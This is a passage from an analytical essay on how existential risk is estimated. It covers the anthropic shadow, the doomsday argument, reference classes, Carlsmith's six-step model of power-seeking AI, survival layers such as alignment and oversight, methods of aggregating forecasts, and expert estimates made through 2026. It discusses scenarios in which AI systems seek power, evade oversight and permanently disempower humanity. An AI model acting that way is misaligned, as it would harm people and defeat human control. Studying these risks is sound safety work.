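The bound fails only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, because every surviving observer would then have a long past, however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall find such regular timing implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing seems to have been far from fixed.

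Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. Thomas agrees that survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would produce, but says that their survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and that the two effects cancel out.

To check this with the volcano example, suppose that people look back over eleven periods of a million years, find one eruption, and compare a high rate of 1 in 2 per period with a low rate of 1 in 11. Among survivors, a record with exactly one eruption is about 4 times as likely under the high rate, which is the effect that Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom describe. But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely under the low rate. Together, the record and the survival favor the low rate by about 72 to 1. One head in eleven coin tosses would favor a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a 1 in 2 chance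 by the same amount.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history. The Martian would exist whatever happened here, so they could treat the long absence of a fatal eruption as evidence of safety without survivorship bias. A human who knows the same facts should reach the same conclusion. The online essay *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* likewise rejects the shadow under both main rival principles for reasoning about one's own existence.

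Thomas's argument is convincing, because the facts a person has should matter more than whether they could have had different ones. The dispute makes little difference to the bound on natural extinction, since the plausible corrections change it by less than a factor of two. It matters more for events that would leave no survivors, for which Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom would discard the historical record.

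### The doomsday argument

Some philosophers have tried to estimate the risk of extinction without any evidence about particular dangers. Their doomsday argument starts from a person's place among all the humans who will ever live. Suppose the total will be either 1 billion or 1 trillion, and both seem equally likely at first. You then learn that you are among the first billion. This was certain if the total is 1 billion, but if it is 1 trillion and you were equally likely to be any of them, the chance was only 1 in 1,000. The probability of the smaller total therefore rises from 50% to 99.9%, so humanity probably has a short future.

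The results vary greatly with the version of the argument. Beard and colleagues report one claim that humanity has less than a 2.5% chance of dying out within 5,100 years, and another that it has a 20% chance of not surviving the next century. They give such arguments their lowest rating on everything except ease of use. They think the arguments might still help in choosing a prior, the probability someone starts with before looking at specific evidence, because a prior matters more when there is little evidence to correct it.

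Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, defends the ordinary rule that people should usually match their credences to the chances they know. If a fair coin toss next year will decide whether humanity has a short future or a long one, someone alive today should put the chance of a short one at 50%, however early in human history they were born. The doomsday argument would make them almost certain that the future will be short. Because the argument gives such a strange answer in a case with known chances, it is a poor source of priors for cases where the chances are unknown.

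### Reference classes for AI

A more common way to choose a prior is to find a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one for their frequency to be informative. Good forecasters often start from such a frequency and then adjust it. This is difficult for superhuman AI, which has no precedent, and some critics think it has no suitable reference class at all. In 2023 Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several candidates anyway. Five of them give a figure for the risk of human extinction within fifty years:

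| Reference class | Lowest figure | Highest figure | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met a newly "superintelligent" species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Other alleged threats of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Accidents with AI systems so far | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Products with serious defects | Almost 0% | 59% | 2.3% |

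The averages for the first two classes differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Someone who compares AI to an asteroid will see little to worry about, while someone who compares it to the arrival of humans among other animals will be alarmed. Each comparison has a weakness, because AI can make plans, unlike an asteroid, and people design AI, whereas mammoths did not design the humans who hunted them.

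Even people who agree on a comparison have to decide which species to count. About half of all species of large animals died out shortly after humans reached them. If humans are the only relevant intelligent species, the average extinction rate is 50%. If all eight species of great apes count, and the other seven caused no extinctions, the average falls to 6.25%. If all 450 or so species of primates count, it falls to 0.11%. The highest estimate is about 450 times the lowest, though all three use the same facts about the extinct animals.

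Past inventions cause a similar problem. None has wiped out humanity, but a frequency of zero would imply that the next one could not do so either. Freitas-Groff therefore uses a standard formula that works as if people had already seen one extra invention and half an extinction. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimated risk from the next one is

0.5/(n + 1)

Grouping the threatening inventions of the past into seven broad categories gives an estimate of about 6%, while listing eighty separate inventions gives about 0.6%. Neither count includes an extinction, so both estimates depend mostly on the formula and on how finely the inventions are divided.

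Combining the classes requires still more judgment. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to intelligent species, followed by known extinction threats, and concludes that a reasonable prior for extinction caused by AI by 2070 could be anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The result also depends on the type of average used. The ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, but their geometric average, the square root of their product, is 0.1%. For the full set of classes, the ordinary average is 3.75%, more than 100 times the geometric average of 0.03%.

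Freitas-Groff also estimates how much of humanity's present resources AI might come to control, partly by looking at how much governments and companies control now. His estimates range from 5% to 60%. He expects the full existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, to fall between the figures for extinction and those for control. This is doubtful, because AI could manage a large share of the economy on people's behalf without catastrophe. Freitas-Groff partly recognizes this when he notes that a takeover could in theory increase human potential.

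Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. That makes reference classes worth using, though more for examining an estimate than for producing one. For example, someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 can be asked why AI should resemble an asteroid more than a new intelligent species, and someone who puts it at 50% can be asked why they exclude the other great apes.

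## Breaking the question into steps, and allowing for a flawed argument

Past frequencies are little help with a technology that has no precedent, so many people split the question about AI into steps, a method forecasters call decomposition. They give each step a probability, assuming every earlier step has happened, and then multiply these probabilities.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the best-known estimate of this kind. He first released the report in April 2021, when he worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on existential risk. It is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over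 people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness) and describes six steps by which they could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070:

| Step | Probability if the earlier steps happen | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
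| 3. Systems that would seek power against people's wishes, but still look attractive to use, are much easier to build than safe ones | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of these systems do seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. They end up permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Steps 3 and 5 lower it most, because Carlsmith was unsure how hard it would be to build systems that behave safely in practice, and thought people would still have a fair chance of stopping the systems responsible after a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He would add a percentage point or two for cases that skip a step, such as someone building APS systems out of curiosity despite little incentive. The figure excludes harm done by people using obedient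 AI.

A product of six probabilities is very sensitive to small changes in the same direction. Lowering each of the first five by 10 percentage points gives a total of 1.8%, while raising each by 10 points gives 12%, almost seven times as much. Few people could explain why a step deserves 50% rather than 40%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

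In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His report still gives the original probability for each step, so readers cannot tell which ones changed. Raising steps 3 and 5 from 40% to 57% each would bring the total above 10%. Someone who is now certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, but keeps his other original probabilities, would get an overall estimate of 7.9%.

Reviewers who used the same six steps disagreed much more. The forecaster Eli Lifland kept 65% for the first step but gave the others 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. The researcher Ben Garfinkel gave the six steps 30%, 80%, 15%, 50%, 30% and 75%, which multiply to 0.4%. Their final estimates differ by a factor of about 75, although their estimates for any single step differ by no more than a factor of five.

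### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that people who use this method tend to reach answers that are too low, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In his main example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% probability, which put Trump's overall chance at about 2%. Trump passed the first four. By Silver's reasoning, Trump then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%.

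Yudkowsky's main explanation is that people find it hard to imagine how much they would learn from each success. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a 40% chance of passing each. His chance of passing the first stage is then exactly 50%. But someone who has passed four stages is probably a strong candidate, so his chance of passing the last two is 72%. The chance of passing all six is

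0.2 × 0.9^6 + 0.8 × 0.4^6 ≈ 11%

This is seven times the 1.6% that comes from multiplying six probabilities of 50%.

Carlsmith's steps could be connected in the same way. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, governments have probably ignored earlier warnings, and they may be just as slow to prevent a takeover. A forecaster who estimates step 5 by imagining today's governments will give it too low a probability.

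Yudkowsky adds that people often overlook other routes to the same outcome, and that they avoid extreme probabilities. If twenty steps each have a 99% chance, all of them will happen 82% of the time. Someone who thinks it overconfident to go above 90% for any step would put the chance of all twenty at 12% at most.

Carlsmith accepts that his method carries these risks. In the forum discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replies that people who don't split up a claim may fail to notice how many things have to happen for it to be true. He also rewrote the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, because he already knew the answer from the longer version and tried to make his probabilities consistent.

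Other people defended the method. Yudkowsky had criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities already assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used such calculations all the time.

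A small survey in Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* gives some idea of how large the bias is. Bates asked 42 readers of online forums that discuss AI risk for the probability of each step in a modified version of Carlsmith's argument. They also gave a direct estimate of the chance that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly whatever people can). The average answers to the steps multiply to 18.7%, while the average direct estimate was 23.2%. Among the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

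Multiplying the steps therefore gave lower answers than estimating directly, as Yudkowsky would expect, but only by about a fifth to a quarter. Part of the gap is legitimate, because a direct estimate can include routes that skip a step. The gap can be larger for individuals. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave the six steps probabilities that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. This is a good reason to compare the product with a direct estimate and look for the cause of any large difference, but the steps are still worth using because a direct estimate gives other people much less to check.

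### Ways to survive

Lifland has a different objection to Carlsmith's steps. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that they should focus on reaching a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than on avoiding a catastrophe. He thinks the focus on avoidance may lead people to underestimate the risk.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from what survival would require. They argue that humanity has four main ways to survive:

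- Technical plateau: the science is too difficult for anyone to build extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues treat these as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so they multiply the four probabilities of failure, each on the assumption that the layers before it have failed. Take someone who puts most hope in alignment and gives the four layers a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of success. The probability that humanity is destroyed is then

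0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216

or about 22%. They work out several other cases in the same way:

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Most hope in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Most hope in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
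| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They reject the strong optimist's figures because each layer faces serious difficulties. A ban, for instance, would need the agreement of countries that all stand to gain from breaking it. They conclude that the risk is significant, for example at least 5%. Even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance to get the risk below 5%.

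Like Carlsmith's approach, this one multiplies the probabilities of things going wrong. They differ mainly in how they treat possibilities that nobody has listed. Carlsmith counts them as survival, which is why he describes estimates based on his premises as lower bounds. Cappelen and colleagues count them as destruction, so their figures are too high if something else could save humanity. They note that one could add a layer for other survival stories. A layer with a 50% chance of success would halve every total in the table. The number of steps therefore affects the estimate here too, since an optimist could keep adding layers just as a skeptic could keep adding stages.

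The two calculations also cover different events. Carlsmith's stops at 2070 and includes only AI systems that seek power. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, include terrorists who misuse AI, and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction. A ban that lasts until 2070 is much easier to imagine than one that lasts for three thousand years. Someone could therefore accept both Carlsmith's 5% and Cappelen and colleagues' 22% without contradiction.

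The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh doubts that one successful layer is enough. Even if AI hit a technical plateau and its abilities stayed limited, using it throughout the economy, government and the military could slowly make these systems more fragile until a shock caused them to collapse. She compares this to a financial crisis, where interdependent banks become vulnerable long before anything triggers a collapse. If the chance of a plateau is 50%, and the chance of a fatal collapse despite it is 10%, this adds 5 percentage points to the moderate optimist's 6.25%.

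Asking how humanity might survive is useful because it requires optimists to explain what they are relying on, but it does not by itself justify a high estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to develop harmful goals can give alignment a 95% chance, and has to defend that figure with the same arguments as before.

### Averaging people who disagree

People who use the same steps still give them very different probabilities. Bates used the survey to argue that ignoring this uncertainty makes the risk look too high. In each of 5,000 simulations, Bates picked one person's answer for each step at random and multiplied the answers. More than half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%. The headline figure, an average over all the simulations, was 1.6%, whereas multiplying the average answer for each step gave 18.7%.

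Low results are common because one low answer makes the whole product low, and a high answer elsewhere can't make up for it. If five steps each have a probability of 60% and the sixth has 5%, the product is about 0.4%. Raising one of the 60% answers to 100% only brings the product to about 0.6%.

The headline figure also depends on the type of average. The ordinary (arithmetic) average of the simulated results is about 9.6%, but Bates used the geometric mean of odds instead. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p). Combining two estimates this way means multiplying their odds, taking the square root, and converting the result back into a probability.

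Suppose that Ana and Ben are estimating the risk of a catastrophe that takes two steps. Ana gives each step 10%, so her total is 1%. Ben gives each step 90%, so his total is 81%. The ordinary average of the totals is 41%. The geometric mean of their odds is

√(1/99 × 81/19) ≈ 0.21

which is a probability of 17%. If someone mixes their answers, as Bates did, there are four possible combinations, with totals of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Both averages then fall, and Bates's survey shows the same pattern:

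| Estimates | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben, each person's answers kept together | 41% | 17% |
| Ana and Ben, answers mixed | 25% | 13% |
| Bates's survey, each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Bates's survey, answers mixed | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing makes sense only if a person's view of one step is unrelated to their view of the others. Ana is more optimistic than Ben about every step, so the mixed totals of 9% match neither person's opinion. Bates concedes that the method works badly when the steps are strongly correlated, but found only limited correlation in the survey.

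The choice of average makes a bigger difference, and the right choice depends on what the estimates represent. If a fair coin toss has set the risk at either 1% or 81%, and nobody knows how the coin landed, the probability of catastrophe is 41%. Anyone who offered bets at the geometric figure of 17% would lose money on average.

The geometric mean is easier to defend for combining several people's opinions about the same evidence. Its supporters cite two large comparisons in which it was more accurate than the ordinary average. It is also sensitive to the difference between 1% and one in a million, which barely affects an ordinary average. This sensitivity can be a weakness, because it gives one very confident person a lot of influence. If Ana's total were one in a million instead of 1%, the geometric mean with Ben's would fall from 17% to 0.2%.

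For decisions about AI, the ordinary average is the better guide. People who disagree about the risk often have different views of how AI works, and it would be reckless to treat an alarming view as almost certainly wrong because someone else is very confident. The survey therefore supports a figure of 10% to 17%, not 1.6%. But Bates is right that an average hides important information. An average of 10% could mean that everyone thinks the danger is moderate, or that the danger is probably tiny but might be enormous. In the second case, research that could show whether it is tiny or enormous would be especially valuable, and Bates recommends spending much more on it.

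### When the argument itself may be wrong

An estimate can also be wrong because the argument behind it is flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability if the argument is sound. The underlying theory could be wrong, the model could misrepresent the problem, or someone could have made a mistake in the calculation. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

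P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose that scientists calculate a risk of one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1 in 10,000. The probability of disaster is then

(1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/10,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/10,000,000

or one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated risk. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a more precise calculation that lowered one in a billion to one in a trillion would make hardly any difference. A separate argument for the same conclusion would help much more. If it also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million, provided that they did not share a mistaken assumption.

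Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. The main argument for safety was that cosmic rays have hit the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years, causing collisions at least as energetic as the collider's, without destroying the Earth.

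*These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, cites a chance of about 1 in 50 million for a strangelet disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) says that physicists have not published a probability for black holes. However, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 1 in 10^40 in a talk at Oxford.

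Ord thinks it reasonable to give a 1 in 1,000 chance that the theories behind the collider are flawed in some important detail. According to *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Reason magazine's report on one of his talks, he gave the example of Lord Kelvin, who used the best physics of his time to calculate that the Sun was 100 million years old. Scientists could reach the current figure of 4.6 billion years only after the discovery of radioactivity.

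If the risk is again 1 in 10,000 when the theory is flawed, the strangelet figure rises about sixfold, from 1 in 50 million to about 1 in 8 million. The black hole figure rises by a factor of 10^33, from 1 in 10^40 to 1 in 10 million. The lower the calculated risk, the less it contributes to the total. Ord and colleagues concluded that the collider's risks were larger than the official estimates.

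This does not show that the collider was dangerous. The 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration, and nobody has a good way to estimate it. Most mistakes in physics have nothing to do with whether the Earth survives, so a flawed argument for safety can easily have a true conclusion. That might justify lowering the 1 in 10,000 to one in a billion, but the total would then be one in a trillion, still 10^28 times Mangano's figure. Even someone confident that the collider is safe should not rely on a figure like 1 in 10^40.

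Ord's example of a flawed model is the Castle Bravo bomb test, where the designers expected a much smaller explosion because of a mistake about lithium. Better arithmetic would not have helped, because the model itself was wrong. Suppose they had put the chance of exceeding their upper estimate of 8 megatons at one in a million if their model was right. If they had also allowed a 1% chance that they had overlooked a reaction, and a 50% chance that such a reaction would take the yield above 8 megatons, the total would have been about 0.5%, or 5,000 times as high. The 1% is hard to choose, because anyone who knew which assumption was wrong would have corrected it.

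Estimates of the risk from AI are much higher than those for the collider, so allowing for a flawed argument can lower them as well as raise them. Suppose someone thinks extinction is 95% likely if MIRI's argument about superintelligence is sound and 5% likely if it isn't. If they give the argument a 60% chance of being sound, their overall estimate should be 59%.

Carlsmith had two doubts about his own argument. It seemed to him to describe "a very specific way things could go", and he expects such specific visions of the future to be wrong in general. He also discussed the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who were far more worried about AI than most people. His probabilities for the six steps already include a rough adjustment for both doubts, though he found it difficult to make.

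## Personal estimates and opinion surveys

Most people who give a probability of existential catastrophe weigh what they know and name a figure, rather than counting past cases or multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. Researchers have collected such figures since the 1990s, first for all dangers together and later mostly for AI. The figures are useful evidence of what informed people believe, but they are hard to compare because people often have different events and periods in mind.

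### Early estimates

The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction within five centuries at 30% in *The End of the World* (1996). At a constant rate, that is about 7% per century. Leslie was a leading defender of the doomsday argument, so someone who rejects it might reach a lower estimate from the same evidence.

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential catastrophe below 25%, but he gave no period. A year later, in *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilization no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. His estimate includes collapses from which civilization could recover, so it is not necessarily more pessimistic than Leslie's. Someone who accepts even odds of collapse but expects recovery nine times out of ten could put the existential risk at 5%.

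In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom ran an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100, from any cause, was 19%. They also asked how likely individual dangers were to kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone. For a natural pandemic the median answers were 60%, 5% and 0.05%, while for superintelligent AI they were 10%, 5% and 5%. The participants evidently thought a natural pandemic would almost always leave survivors, but an AI disaster large enough to kill a million people could easily kill everyone.

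Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution, partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Participants gave weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) a 5% chance of causing extinction, the same as AI. Nanotechnology has since almost disappeared from discussions of extinction risk, which suggests that the answers partly reflected what people in the field were talking about at the time.

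### Ord's estimates

Ord published the best-known set of estimates in *The Precipice* in 2020. They are for an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, which is a broader event than extinction. The median answers from the Oxford conference are alongside for comparison:

| Danger | Ord, existential catastrophe within 100 years | Oxford conference, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploding star | 1 in 1 billion | – |
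| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1 million | – |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | – |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | – |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | – |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | 1 in 50 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | – |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | – |
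| All dangers together | 1 in 6 | About 1 in 5 |

Ord warned that his figures show only the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that means a range of about 3% to 30%. AI accounts for more than half of his total estimate of one in six. If the risks are independent and the other figures stay the same, varying the AI figure across that range moves the total from about 11% to 36%.

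In February 2024, Ord considered how four of the dangers had changed since he wrote the book. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to fighting each other, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also stopped paying for it. Ord had kept his estimate low partly because scientists knew of no way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction, so larger arsenals would matter to it.

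He saw no clear rise or fall in the risk from pandemics. During Covid-19, scientists had several vaccines ready within a year, whereas the previous record, for a mumps vaccine in the 1960s, was about four years. But health institutions performed worse than he expected, governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and AI models were making it easier to learn how to engineer a pathogen.

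His verdict on AI was also mixed. A new race between the largest technology companies worried him, but governments' growing interest in the danger encouraged him. He was partly reassured that the leading systems were now language models, which had been trained on a great deal of writing about human values and were not inherently agents. This is less reassuring now that companies have turned language models into agents that can work for days without supervision.

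Ord left his figures unchanged. He had rounded most of them to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none of the risks had changed by that much. A risk could therefore double without changing the published figure.

### Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. In the fall of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% took part, 2,778 people in all. Grace and colleagues randomly gave them different versions of a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

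| Version of the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI cause this | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes this | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future advances in AI cause this within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Most researchers (68%) thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but many of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or something as bad.

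The second median (10%) should not be higher than the first (5%), because losing control of AI is only one way in which advances in AI could cause a catastrophe. It was probably higher because naming a particular route made the disaster easier to imagine. The wording therefore accounts for part of the difference, and neither median is precise.

These answers are now three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. A February 2026 survey covers a very different group, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading people in the field. The organizers asked them for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

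The question did not mention AI, so the answers cover every cause. One attendee thought most of the risk came from the wider effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapsed. People also interpreted "disempowerment" differently, so two people with the same expectations could give very different answers. Another attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. A third counted disempowerment only if few or none of humanity's values survived.

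Differences in when respondents expected powerful AI explain little of their disagreement about the risk. The survey also asked when AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Respondents who expected this sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation.

Surveys about lesser disasters can produce figures similar to extinction estimates. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reproduces results from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland on "catastrophic harm" from AI between 2025 and 2030. Experts estimated that, on the current path, dangerous AI capabilities had a 21.5% chance of causing such harm and false information had a 12.8% chance. Few people would give false information a 12.8% chance of causing human extinction by 2030, so these figures should not be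 compared with extinction estimates.

### Public statements in 2026

These estimates reached a much larger audience on September 8, 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans. The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes Hubinger's post in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

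This is one of the clearer public estimates because it specifies the event, the cause and the period, but it gives only a lower limit, so it is consistent with a belief of either 11% or 60%. NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* notes that the figure is Hubinger's own and not Anthropic's. In a later post, Hubinger described the risk from current Claude models as low and said the real fear was superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself. Hubinger's estimate therefore does not contradict Anthropic's low rating of the risk from its existing models.

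Hubinger's figure also need not conflict with Ord's estimate of 10% over a century, because someone who expects superintelligence within a few years could believe that nearly all of the century's risk falls in this decade.

In October, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% (Irving 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, but he gives no date by which the deaths would occur. He does not claim that the figure is precise, and uses it to show that several basic disputes about AI remain unresolved.

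A figure of 50% can be a considered judgment or a way of expressing ignorance. Ignorance alone does not justify it, because the figure would depend on how someone divided up the possibilities. Someone who gave survival and extinction equal probabilities would put extinction at 50%, but adding permanent loss of control as a third equal possibility would lower that to 33%. Irving offers reasons, about what AI could do, what might motivate it and how people might respond, and the estimate deserves only as much confidence as those reasons.

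In a September essay for *The Guardian*, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, without giving a timeframe. In October, he told a summit that AI had a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). He described the figure as an intuitive judgment based on experience rather than a formal model. The two estimates match only if a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, and soon. But in Christiano's estimates, most people survive at least the first ten years in about half of the takeover scenarios.

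Other well-known estimates are less specific. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which might include disasters that humanity could recover from. The Week's *The god in the machine* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives about a 70% chance that AI will catastrophically harm or wipe out humanity. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, gives the highest prominent estimate, 99.99%.

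People who consider the risk low often give no number. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", Scribner reports. Nobody can turn this into a probability without knowing how likely LeCun thinks a nuclear holocaust is. Newport does not believe that agents built on language models can by themselves become superintelligent and create an existential risk, though he thinks they could do great harm. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the risk is "not zero" and that anything more would be guessing.

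One researcher understood Joshua Achiam, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, to put the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone by 2032 at about one in a million. Someone could reach such a low figure by doubting that sufficiently powerful AI will arrive by then, or by expecting that misalignment will be mild or that a takeover would leave survivors. Doubts about timing are not enough on their own, because even if such AI had only a 1% chance of arriving by 2032, the risk if it did arrive would have to be just 1 in 10,000 to produce a one-in-a-million estimate.

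The more specific estimates are easier to compare side by side:

| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Superintelligent AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 5% (median) |
| Ord, 2020 | Unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% (median) |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | By 2100 | 25% (median) |
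| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Turner, 2026 | AI kills humanity | 10 years | 33% |
| Irving, 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | Not stated | About 50% |

Only Hubinger's and Turner's figures cover the same event over the same period. They are compatible, since one in three is more than 10%.

### Why the figures differ

Much of the gap between the two recent surveys probably comes from whom the organizers invited. People who think existential risk is negligible rarely become leaders in the effort to reduce it, so a survey at a summit for those leaders will produce high estimates. One critic objected that the attendees mostly held similar views, and that some had read influential memos before they answered. An organizer agreed that the event selected people worried about existential risk, but thought that many had answered before reading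 the memos. Selection can also lower the estimates in surveys of AI researchers, because someone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to build it and so not be surveyed.

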